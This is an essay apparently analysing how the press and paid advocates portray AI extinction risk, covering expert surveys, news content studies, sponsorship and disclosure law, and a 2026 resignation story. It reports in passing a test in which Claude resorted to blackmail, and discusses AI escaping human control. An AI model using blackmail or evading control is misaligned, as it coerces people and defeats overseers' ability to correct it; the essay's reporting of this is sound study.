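The excerpts made it harder for people to tell the well-liked films from the others. In one version of the experiment, people who saw only the table gave the well-liked films 35 points more on average, while people who also read the excerpts gave them about 30 points more. Across three versions, the effect ranged from 0.29 to 0.59 standard deviations, which is small to medium. It was largest when participants had to read and rate each excerpt. In that version, people who read the opposing excerpts also thought the critics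 agreed much less with one another, although they could see the exact counts and knew that the excerpts came from the extremes.

Koehler then repeated the test with 402 people and a panel of economists. Each participant saw how many economists agreed with one of four statements. The panel largely agreed on two, about a carbon tax and surge pricing, and was divided on the other two, about robots and the minimum wage. Participants who also read a comment from each side perceived less agreement among the economists. Even on the statements most economists accepted, they were less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

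If a podcast host books two guests from opposite extremes and tells the audience that each represents the views of only one expert in ten, listeners may believe the numbers and still come away thinking the field is more divided than it is.

Imundo (2021), working with the psychologist David Rapp, found more encouraging results in later experiments on how contrarian arguments about climate change affect readers. The arguments lowered readers' estimates of how much experts agree, whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise, and even when a statement of the majority view appeared alongside them. But when readers afterwards saw a statement about the weight of the evidence, their estimates did not fall, and some rose.

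The two results are compatible. Koehler gave everybody the counts, so he measured how much harm opposing quotations do when readers have the numbers, not how much the numbers help. Without the table, his participants might have misjudged the experts' agreement by much more. Imundo and Rapp's readers got a plain statement after the arguments, which is probably easier to use than a table of counts. A reporter who wants to quote a dissenter without misleading readers should therefore say in words, after the quotation, how common the dissent is.

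### Whether there is a consensus on AI risk to hide

Reporters can easily write a weight-of-evidence statement about climate change because nearly all climate scientists agree on what is already happening. For AI risk, they have to describe a wide range of probabilities, and whether a pair of quotations is balanced depends on what question the experts were asked.

Whether giving two sides equal space is fair depends on the question being reported. About three-quarters of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster below 25%. An article that gave equal space to someone who says this will happen and someone who says it won't would make researchers seem more alarmed than they are. But about half of them put the chance at 10% or more, so equal space would be about right in an article on whether the risk is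 at least that high. Quoting nine people who dismiss the risk for each person who takes it seriously would then make researchers seem less concerned than they are.

It is also unclear whose opinions should count. Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems work, but most have no forecasting record. Superforecasters have good records, but only on questions that resolve within a few years. AI safety researchers have studied the arguments most closely, but many chose the field because they were already worried. Surveying only one of these groups partly determines the answer, so "experts say" is not precise enough.

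Finally, experts can hold opinions on questions that the evidence doesn't settle. Climate scientists agree largely because they have measured the same warming and tested the same explanations. AI researchers can run experiments on present systems, such as the test in which Claude resorted to blackmail, but nobody can observe how often superhuman AI causes human extinction. A median estimate of 10% is the middle of many informed guesses, so reporters would misdescribe it if they wrote that "the evidence suggests a 10% risk".

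An accurate summary of the AI Impacts result might read as follows:

In a December 2024 survey, about half of the AI researchers who replied put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 10% or more. About a quarter put it at 25% or more, and about a quarter put it at 1% or less. Nine in ten of those invited did not reply, and nobody has a tested method of making such estimates.

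This is much longer than "experts see a 10% chance of extinction", and an editor may have room for only one sentence. In that case, it would be more useful to report that a quarter of researchers say 1% or less and a quarter say 25% or more than to report the median. Readers who see only the median could easily think that most researchers put the chance at about 10%, when in fact the field is divided, and the two quarters show roughly by how much.

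### The Washington Post's sentence about most experts

In April 2026, the Washington Post published an article about groups that train and pay content creators to warn people about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer republished it. According to one sentence in the article, most AI experts in academia and industry believe there is "no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the entire species". The article says these experts argue that doomsday forecasts overestimate existing technology and underestimate how complicated the real world is. It gives no source for these claims.

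If "imminent" means within the next few years, the sentence is partly right. Soon after the article appeared, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1%, even if AI progresses rapidly. Extinction would be even less likely. The doubt about scientific support also has some basis, since even Hinton, who is very worried, says nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

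But thinking something is unlikely is different from saying there is no scientific support for it. None of the main surveys asked about scientific support, so the claim that most experts deny it has no visible basis. The sentence also attributes particular arguments to this majority. Some sceptics do make them, but the charge of overestimating existing technology misses much of what the groups in the article warn about, which is superintelligent AI that nobody has built yet.

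Most readers would probably not read "imminent" narrowly. Because the article is about people who fear human extinction, they would naturally conclude that most experts reject that fear altogether. The surveys contradict this. AI Impacts had not yet published its latest results in April 2026, but its 2023 survey was available, and at least half of the researchers in it put the risk at 5% or more, with no time limit.

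Imundo and Rapp's result makes the error more serious. The sentence is a weight-of-evidence statement, the kind that can correct a reader's view of expert opinion, so a wrong one can presumably distort that view. The article quotes no AI researcher who makes the sceptical argument, so readers have nothing to compare the statement with.

The Post could have written, in fewer words than the original, "Few AI experts expect a catastrophe in the next few years, but at least half of the researchers in a 2023 survey put the eventual risk of one at 5% or more." The sentence "Half of AI experts warn that AI could wipe out humanity" would be equally bad in the other direction, because a researcher who ticks 10% in a questionnaire isn't issuing a warning.

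### What news about AI actually covers

One sentence is weak evidence about the press in general. Content analyses, in which researchers classify large numbers of articles, are better evidence of whether alarm or dismissal dominates.

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India, and extracted 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. They then used software to label each sentence with semantic frames, the types of situation that its words evoke. "Warn", for instance, evokes a situation with a speaker, a message and a recipient.

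The number of articles rose from an average of 132 a month to 842, and the share containing at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The sites therefore went from publishing about 50 such articles a month to about 377, over seven times as many. This increase was mostly due to the growth in AI news overall and only slightly due to the larger share of articles with these frames.

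Ryazanov and colleagues also had two people read 400 of the sentences that contained danger frames, half from before the release and half from after. One reader judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. In most of the remaining sentences, AI either helped against a danger or had no clear connection with it.

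Ryazanov and colleagues call the later coverage more alarmist, but their figures don't measure its accuracy. Much of the increase came from specific problems such as fraud and cheating in exams, which ChatGPT had made easier. The share of sentences about vague or very broad threats also roughly doubled, to about 30% of those the readers checked, and these are better evidence of alarmism. The collection ends on 31 May 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so it misses nearly all the coverage of that statement.

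A larger study shows how coverage of extinction compares with coverage of AI's other harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos, covers 42,853 articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The language model GPT-4o identified 16,312 articles that reported a negative effect of AI and sorted the effects into categories. An article could fall into several categories.

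| Type of risk | Share of articles reporting a negative effect |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in fewer than 3% of all 42,853 articles about AI. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because the model's sorting was mediocre, with an F1 score of 0.60 (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect). But the error would have to be enormous for extinction to have been a leading topic. AI researchers' worries followed a similar order in the AI Impacts survey, where far more of them were concerned about false information than about powerful AI with badly set goals.

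This doesn't fit the common complaint that the public hears only about utopia or apocalypse. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, an opinion article by a critic of "doomer" coverage, makes that complaint but also cites a post that might reconcile it with the figures. In the since-deleted 2023 post, a Guardian journalist wrote that his article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as the one on best-case scenarios. If every article on existential risk had five times as many readers as every other article about AI's harms, 7% of the articles would account for 28% of the reading. One pair of articles can't establish that ratio, but it shows how a topic that newsrooms rarely cover could still make up a large share of what people read.

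In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, compared American outlets by political leaning. They used GPT-4o to sort the harms in 7,893 articles into a different set of categories, this time with much better accuracy. They took each outlet's political leaning from the website Media Bias Fact Check.

| Type of risk | Left-wing outlets | Right-wing outlets |
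|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-wing outlets wrote about discrimination more often than left-wing ones, but the cases differed. Right-wing outlets covered chatbots that seemed biased against conservatives, and Google's Gemini depicting America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets covered mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour, and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. On the safety of AI systems themselves, left-wing outlets tended to write about weak safeguards and right-wing outlets about loss of control and extinction. In the 27-country study, too, existential risk was somewhat more common in right-wing outlets (9.1% of articles) than in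 left-wing ones (6.8%), although the model's errors could explain a gap that small.

So an American who reads only one side's outlets may learn about different dangers than a neighbour who reads only the other side's, and each may think the other is ignoring the real problem. It is unknown how far this held after October 2024. The two studies share a research team and a data source, so they don't independently confirm each other. Both also leave out most paywalled articles.

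### Present harms against future risks

Journalists also divide the people who worry about AI into two camps, one concerned with present harms and the other with future catastrophe. The division became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers who study AI's dangers objected that the letter drew attention to speculative risks and away from harms the industry was already causing.

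In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) call the resulting stereotypes Ethics and Alignment. People in the Ethics camp supposedly care about bias and inequality, see society as the root of the problem and think AI is overhyped. Those in the Alignment camp supposedly care about extinction, see the problem as technical and believe the hype.

They argue that these stereotypes fit few real people. Both groups want regulation, and both think that technology companies neglect their responsibilities. People from both groups have together supported restrictions on non-consensual deepfakes and legal protection for independent testers of AI. On other questions, such as whether companies should release powerful models for anyone to modify, a person's answer may not match either stereotype. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are also misleading, because biased decisions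 will still be a problem in twenty years and AI that escapes control might be a problem in five years.

In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents were seriously concerned about false information and 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% must have been seriously concerned about both.

Bristow and colleagues blame traditional and social media for exaggerating the conflict, and note that talk of extinction brings media companies attention and revenue. But they don't measure the exaggeration, and they withhold some of their references to protect the people involved, so this part of their case is hard to check. They also describe a real disagreement, in which the Alignment camp thinks people will eventually be able to build AI agents that nobody can control, while the Ethics camp thinks the chance of this in the foreseeable future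 is negligible. Much of the argument about urgency and money follows from this difference.

The "two camps" story tends to hide this crux. A reporter who asks whether society should worry about bias or extinction will get an argument about priorities, like the one Mitchell made at the Munk Debate. It would be more useful to ask people in both camps how likely they think AI is to escape human control and what evidence would change their minds. The reporter could also check whether funding work on one danger reduces funding for the other, since both camps often assume the answer.

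Journalists may also make the story of two camps truer by repeating it. People who agree with both camps on some points can explain each to the other, but they are awkward to quote in such a story. If reporters keep calling people who fit a camp, as the Rolodex hypothesis predicts, researchers who want to be quoted will have a reason to join one.

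## Paid advocacy and arguments about motive

Researchers get publicity when journalists call them, but companies and campaign groups also pay people directly to talk about AI. Each side accuses the other of buying support. The accusation covers four arrangements, which can distort debate in different ways.

A sponsor pays a creator to deliver a particular message. A training programme gives creators money, housing or advice, in the hope that they will keep talking about its subject afterwards. An owner buys the outlet and then employs the people who decide what it broadcasts. Someone with a financial interest in the topic, such as an investor in AI companies who argues against regulating them, may receive nothing for speaking but still gains if the audience believes her.

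When judging a sponsored video, it helps most to know who wrote the script. For a training programme, it helps most to know who was admitted and what they had to produce. If a company owns the show, the main question is whether the hosts can criticise the company and keep their jobs. A financial interest is harder to assess, because nobody can see how much it affects what the speaker says.

### Money behind the warnings

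ControlAI, a British AI safety non-profit, reaches far more viewers through paid videos on other channels than through its own. The videos on its YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A single paid collaboration in 2025 drew 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the science channel SciShow drew 1.8 million.

Hank Green of SciShow said he takes a range of views on AI seriously but leans towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us". ControlAI therefore paid for access to his audience without having convinced him. Someone who saw only the sponsored episode could easily think Green is more worried than he is, though he has also published unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype.

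*Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), a post on the blog fromjason.xyz, objects that this was more than ordinary sponsorship. In an ordinary sponsorship, such as a tablet review that pauses to advertise a screen protector, the reviewer still chooses the topic. Here, the blogger complains, "The video itself is the advertisement." Both arrangements are called "sponsored", so viewers learn little from the word about how far the money shaped the video.

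The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, runs an accelerator for digital media. It has funded 30 projects since 2025 and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in the San Francisco area, required about a dozen creators to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society. The rule didn't require them to take a particular position, and they could satisfy it with videos about jobs. Its organisers say more than half of the fellows later received funding or partnerships from groups including ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. Fellows who hope for such support have a reason to please those groups, even if nobody tells them what to say.

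Plz Don't Kill Us, a bootcamp held in Berkeley in July 2026, set looser rules on content. Nearly 60 creators lived there rent-free for a month, and anyone who failed to post a short video each day had to leave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid part of the cost. The organisers urged fellows not to feel obliged to mention AI, and one organiser, Ronny Fernandez, said he would encourage videos that argued against taking extinction risk seriously. A reporter who watched hundreds of the fellows' videos for Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* saw none that made that argument.

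The absence of sceptics is unlikely to be chance. Suppose 20 of the fellows made videos about the risk, and each had a one-in-four chance of being a sceptic, roughly the share of AI researchers who put the risk at 1% or less. The probability of finding no sceptic among them would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. But this doesn't show that anyone suppressed dissent. People who find the risk absurd rarely apply to a month-long bootcamp with that name, and some fellows may have heard the arguments and found them convincing. Others may have wanted to fit in. Fernandez said there is always "some incentive to agree with people around you who are running a thing".

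Not all of the fellows' videos made AI look bad. One fellow's TikTok debunking false claims about data centres' water use drew more than 6 million views. Transformer is close to the groups in the article because its publisher runs a fellowship that funds reporters, so it had little reason to falsely report that sceptics were missing.

### Money behind the reassurance

The AI industry's best-documented spending goes to elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It opposes rules it thinks would hold back AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that it has received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Public First Action, which wants stricter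 rules, has received $40 million from Anthropic.

Many of the resulting advertisements never mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Donald Trump's movement and another that praised a Texas Republican for belonging to it. Groups that Public First Action funds also courted voters from both parties. The spending totals are therefore good evidence of who is trying to influence Congress, but much weaker evidence of what the public hears about AI risk.

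Build American AI, a non-profit offshoot of Leading the Future, addresses the public more directly. At launch, its organisers planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising within months, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. By August 2026 it had about $50 million in cash, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. The source of most of that money is not public. Leading the Future had spent about $52 million by the November election, and $40 million of that went to its two main super PACs, so it can have supplied at most about a quarter of Build American AI's cash.

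Build American AI also spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements that asked people for their contact details, then presented the list of more than 500,000 names as a grassroots movement, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. Each name cost roughly a dollar. The people are probably real, but tapping a button to help America "beat China" shows little about what they think of AI regulation.

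The magazine WIRED reported that Build American AI also paid influencers. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* summarises WIRED's findings. Lifestyle creators first promoted American innovation, and marketing agencies then offered $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. WIRED's sources were an employee of one agency and several creators who had received offers. OpenAI and the software company Palantir denied funding the campaign.

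In the suggested script, the creator says she has just found out how hard China is trying to overtake the United States, and that she worries about her children's data. Even if everything in the script about China is accurate, a creator who reads it out may not have just found this out or have that worry. The script also doesn't answer the safety argument. Viewers would hear that America must win the race, but not whether the resulting AI systems would be safe, which makes the debate shallower even without false statements about AI risk.

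Andreessen Horowitz has its own training programme, the eight-week New Media Fellowship in San Francisco. A couple of weeks after it finished, the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen described the "inner party" of AI doomerism as "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". Dark money is political spending whose donors are secret, and Build American AI's spending also fits that description. Transformer does not report the fellowship's budget or any requirement that fellows discuss AI, so the programme shows only that both sides train creators.

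On 2 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had bought TBPN, a live weekday talk show about technology. The price was reportedly in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026). IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Buys TBPN* puts the audience at about 70,000 viewers per episode. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s OpenAI just bought popular talk show TBPN* reports that the show earned $5 million from advertising in 2025 and expected $30 million in 2026, but that OpenAI decided to close the advertising business. OpenAI must therefore expect some other benefit. Its announcement mentions a "constructive conversation" about AI and the team's help with its own communications and marketing.

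OpenAI promised that TBPN, the tech talk show it acquired, would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he didn't expect the hosts to go any easier on the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026). But the team reports to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs and has blamed "doomers" for inflammatory rhetoric. Lehane told Semafor that the show will be more effective the more independent it is. That gives OpenAI a reason not to interfere, but the hosts might still avoid upsetting their employer without being told to.

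Without advertisers, TBPN has less need to chase attention, which critics of the media might consider an improvement. But its new owner has a great deal at stake in how people see AI. One could test TBPN's independence by comparing how often it invited OpenAI's critics before and after the sale, and by checking whether it covers bad news about OpenAI differently from bad news about Anthropic.

### What American law requires people to disclose

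American law often doesn't require creators to reveal who paid for a video about AI. Under the Endorsement Guides of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates commercial advertising, a person who recommends a product should disclose any connection with its seller that would affect how people judge the recommendation. The Guides are not regulations, but the FTC can sue over deceptive practices. The FTC explains in its advice to consumers that the Guides apply only to advertising by or for a marketer. A spokesperson told CNN (2024) that the agency's rules can cover only content related to "commerce". Videos that warn about extinction or China often fall outside these rules because they don't normally sell anything.

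The Federal Election Commission (FEC) requires "paid for by" notices on political advertisements, including online ones. When it updated these rules in January 2024, it said they don't apply "where an individual is paid to create or share political content". Campaign Legal Center asked the agency to end this exemption in its *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025). The exemption was still in force in July 2026, according to Weber's *How to Close the Federal Election Commission’s Dark Money Loophole* (2026). Political committees must report their spending, but they often pay creators through an agency, so the creators' names don't appear in the reports.

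| Paid communication | Does federal law require viewers to be told who paid? |
|---|---|
| An AI company pays a creator to recommend its chatbot | The creator should disclose the connection |
| A super PAC places an online advertisement for a candidate | Yes |
| A super PAC pays a creator to praise the candidate | No |
| A safety group pays a creator to warn about extinction | Apparently not |
| An industry group pays a creator to warn about China | Apparently not |

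Closing the FEC's exemption would probably change only the third case. According to Political Law Briefing, when the agency considered rules for people paid to republish content, it had in mind content that calls for a candidate's election or defeat, or asks for contributions. Such rules would probably still not cover a video that names no candidate. Some states have broader rules.

Platforms also have their own rules. In 2024, Meta let creators post paid political content if the organisation behind it had registered, while TikTok banned political advertising. TikTok removed one sponsored video only after CNN pointed it out. These rules are hard to enforce when neither the creator nor the sponsor discloses the payment, and a platform may not regard a patriotic video about AI as political.

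Labels can also be incomplete. WIRED reported that an Instagram creator with 1.4 million followers marked a post for Build American AI as an advertisement but initially didn't name the group. The Insider later found that the caption had changed to include the name. Even with the name, viewers would not have known who funded the group, because non-profits of this kind don't have to identify their donors. The exemption also covers Public First Action, though Anthropic's gift to it is public.

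Ari Cohn, a free-speech lawyer, objects to stricter rules because he doesn't want people to need a lawyer before they post about politics. A rule limited to paid posts wouldn't affect most people, but a small creator with one sponsor might still struggle to tell which messages count. When applied to the FEC's exemption, his objection is a stronger argument against a complicated definition of political content than against requiring a plain statement of who paid.

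### The argument from motive

People on both sides treat payments and financial interests as evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Their argument usually has four steps:

1. The speaker, or whoever pays the speaker, gains if the public believes a claim.
2. People who gain from a claim tend to make it whether or not it is true.
3. The speaker's word is therefore weak evidence for the claim.
4. The claim is therefore false or not worth considering.

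The first three steps are often reasonable, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why. It can be written with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false:

odds after hearing the speaker = odds before × P(speaker says it, if true) / P(speaker says it, if false)

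Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. The table shows what she should believe after various speakers tell her the system is dangerous. The percentages are invented.

| Speaker | Says it if true | Says it if false | Listener's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with nothing at stake | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Expert who gains if people believe it | 90% | 60% | 14% |
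| Spokesperson who always says it | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Expert who loses if people believe it | 30% | 3% | 53% |

The spokesperson's statement leaves the listener's estimate at 10%. A motive can make a statement uninformative, but it doesn't make the opposite claim more likely. That would require the speaker to be more inclined to call the system dangerous when it isn't than when it is.

The fourth step would also lead to a contradiction if people applied it evenly. Safety groups have a motive to say the risk is serious and AI investors have a motive to say it isn't, so both claims would be false. In practice, people apply the argument only to their opponents. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, while the fromjason.xyz post calls the warnings a strategy to put the technology "in the hands of a few billionaires".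 Merve Hickok, head of the non-profit Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the Inquirer that money on both sides has polarised the field, so policymakers now treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist.

### Do AI companies gain from warnings?

A warning from an AI company belongs in either the second or the fourth row of the table, depending on whether the company gains from it. Critics who think the company does gain often call such warnings criti-hype. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word for criticism that repeats a technology's inflated claims and so promotes them. A critic can do this sincerely and without pay, so evidence of her honesty wouldn't refute a charge of criti-hype.

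Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses the word more narrowly, for companies that exaggerate the dangers of their own products to make them seem powerful. This is a claim about motive, and the industry's spending is partial evidence against it. If frightening the public were good for business, OpenAI would have less reason to buy a talk show, and Brockman would have less reason to fund a network that promises to fight "misinformation" about AI. But the same warning could impress investors and alarm voters, so a company might profit from it while paying to limit the damage with voters.

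Jones himself doesn't take the fourth step. He thinks journalists repeat extinction estimates without asking for evidence, but he also regards AI that builds biological weapons or attacks infrastructure as a serious risk.

A related charge is that large AI companies seek regulatory capture, or regulation shaped to suit themselves, by talking about catastrophe to obtain licensing rules that smaller rivals and developers of open models can't afford to meet. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action is consistent with this charge, but also with a sincere wish for safer AI. Anthropic's response to rules that would cost it more than its rivals, or that threaten its own plans, would reveal more about its motives.

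The theory that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies fits poorly with safety groups that want an immediate halt to work on superintelligence, since a halt would hurt the leading companies most. Yet some of the movement's donors have a stake in those companies. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of its most influential funders, were early investors in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, rejects the theory but worries that some advocates are "too cozy" with the companies and hesitate to propose measures that would hurt them. If he is right, the financial interest weakens the movement's demands.

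The commercial motive for reassurance is more obvious. Investors in AI companies could lose a great deal from strict rules, so their claims that such rules are unnecessary should carry less weight. But that motive explains little about why a quarter of surveyed AI researchers put the risk of extinction or a similar disaster at 1% or less. Many of them may have a stake in their field's reputation, but Leading the Future did not pay them to take the survey.

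### Arguments and measurements

A speaker's motive matters most when the audience has only the speaker's word, and much less when the speaker gives an argument that others can examine. LeCun's claim that AI assistants will block manipulative AI, much as filters block spam, would be just as strong or weak if an industry group had paid him to make it. Readers who knew of such a payment would have reason to look harder for objections he left out, but they would still have to find them.

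In November 2026, Model Republic reported in *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to promote articles, most of which favoured the AI industry. Only three of the articles were cautionary about AI, and most of the posts didn't mention a payment. The investigation comes from the Midas Project, an AI safety watchdog with an obvious interest in embarrassing the industry, but others can repeat its measurements.

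However, much of its evidence doesn't depend on trusting the watchdog. The reporter, Philip Dowdell, followed shortened links in the posts and found that they passed through a tracking address before reaching the article. Some led to pages whose web addresses listed Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company, as the source of the click. He found more than 8,000 posts with such links, most unrelated to AI, and published data that others can check.

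The links are good evidence that Urban Legend tracked the posts. They are weaker evidence that each influencer received money, and they don't show who the client was. Radauskas (2026) notes that nobody has proved a connection to Nvidia, but the article's headline, *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, calls the influencers paid without the investigation's "likely."

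Motives can still affect which measurements people see. Suppose a laboratory runs 20 tests, each with a 5% chance of producing an alarming result by luck. The chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A group that wanted to alarm people could publish only the alarming results, and a group that wanted to reassure them could publish only the others. Every published number would be correct in both cases. Outsiders can guard against this by asking for a list of all the tests and repeating the published ones. A company's motives still matter when it has not released the model, because outsiders can't repeat the tests and have to take its word for the results.

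## The extinction story of September 2026 and public opinion

Most people who read Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 had little evidence beyond his word. Within a week he had appeared on national television, Anthropic's chief executive had largely agreed with him, and pollsters were asking Americans whether AI would destroy humanity.

### From a resignation post to the White House

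Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier that year because it had a reputation for taking safety more seriously, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. On 8 September he announced his resignation in seven posts on X and an interview with the Wall Street Journal.

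AI was already in the news. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a coordinated slowdown. On the day itself, OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

Coxon's most widely repeated claim was that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. The rest of the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish translation, is more of an argument. Coxon predicted superhuman systems that could hack anything and acquire real power. He wrote that many executives choose their words carefully for the press but admit their fears in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken the danger to heart, while those at Anthropic understood it but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get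 there first. He hoped American laboratories would agree on a pace, and thought that avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities.

Axios reported that week that the post had over 110 million views, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* soon put the figure above 125 million. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), put it at 169 million by 13 September, 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI. View counts overstate the number of readers, because X can count the same person more than once and many people scroll past.

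On 9 September Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and put the risk at over 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Television coverage followed at once. Coxon told Bret Baier of Fox News that he saw very intelligent AI systems and "hard proof that we don't know how to control them". He told Ari Melber of MS NOW that it could be "lights out" for humanity. *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026), a Fox News column republished by WFMD, observes that the sheer volume of coverage fuelled a sense of crisis.

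Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," and published an essay in favour of slowing AI development. paddo describes the essay as a plan to keep building, which is compatible with slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also supported a slower pace. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

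When asked whether he had concerns about AI, President Trump replied, "I don't have any". He said a strong and smart president was the only guardrail the United States needed, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. China dismissed the American executives' warnings as "fearmongering".

### Testing the criticisms

Critics of the coverage made several accusations, some of which contradict each other. For instance, it would be odd for a post meant as a marketing stunt for Anthropic to accuse the company of gambling with people's lives.

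*Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) accuses the press of repeating frightening claims for which Coxon and others gave "zero evidence". Coxon's thread indeed doesn't explain how AI would kill everyone, and *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) also criticises this omission. On television he named hacking, persuasion and biological weapons, but listing possible means is not evidence that AI will use them.

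However, Coxon's most famous sentence was about what AI developers believe, and Hubinger confirmed part of that within a day. A reporter should have asked separately how common the belief is and whether it is justified. Bode also attacks the claim that software has "gone sentient", which the thread doesn't make. An AI system could be dangerous without being conscious, so disproving sentience would not refute Coxon's warning.

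The Fox News column argues that journalists had no means of judging the threat because experts disagree. That is true of the probability of extinction, but journalists could have checked most of the rest of the story. A reporter without technical training could look up AI Impacts' 2023 survey and check whether two employees' opinions are typical.

There is more evidence for the accusation of coordination. Townhall (2026), a conservative outlet, reports that three well-known advocates of AI regulation reposted Coxon's announcement within 15 minutes, although his account had been almost inactive. It also reports that he received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who funds AI safety groups. Coxon answered "Not at all" when Baier asked whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward.

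That answer was at best incomplete. Coxon later said that he made the decision alone but then asked friends and people who work on AI safety for advice. According to Hindustan Times, they soon helped to spread his message. An interview with a national newspaper also has to be arranged. So he had help with the announcement, but nothing on record shows that anyone else wrote it, paid for it or persuaded him to resign, and a four-year-old scholarship is weak evidence that anyone did.

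The evidence that Coxon was marketing Anthropic is weak. He left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, though Townhall reports that he stayed less than two months. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he accused that company too.

It is more reasonable to suspect the people who stayed, because Anthropic was weeks from going public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. Axios notes that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or fear marketing. Telling future shareholders that the company has no plan for controlling its most powerful product would be unlikely to attract them, but the record doesn't rule out mixed motives.

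Finally, some people said that the view was old and the press had ignored it. They were right that it was old. Musk had put the risk as high as 20%, and Amodei had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That interview counts against Coxon's claim that executives hide their fears, though "badly" is also the kind of careful word he had in mind. "Ignored" is too strong, because newspapers had covered the 2023 warnings. But existential risk appeared in fewer than 3% of the AI articles that Allaham and colleagues studied, so a casual news reader could easily have missed it.

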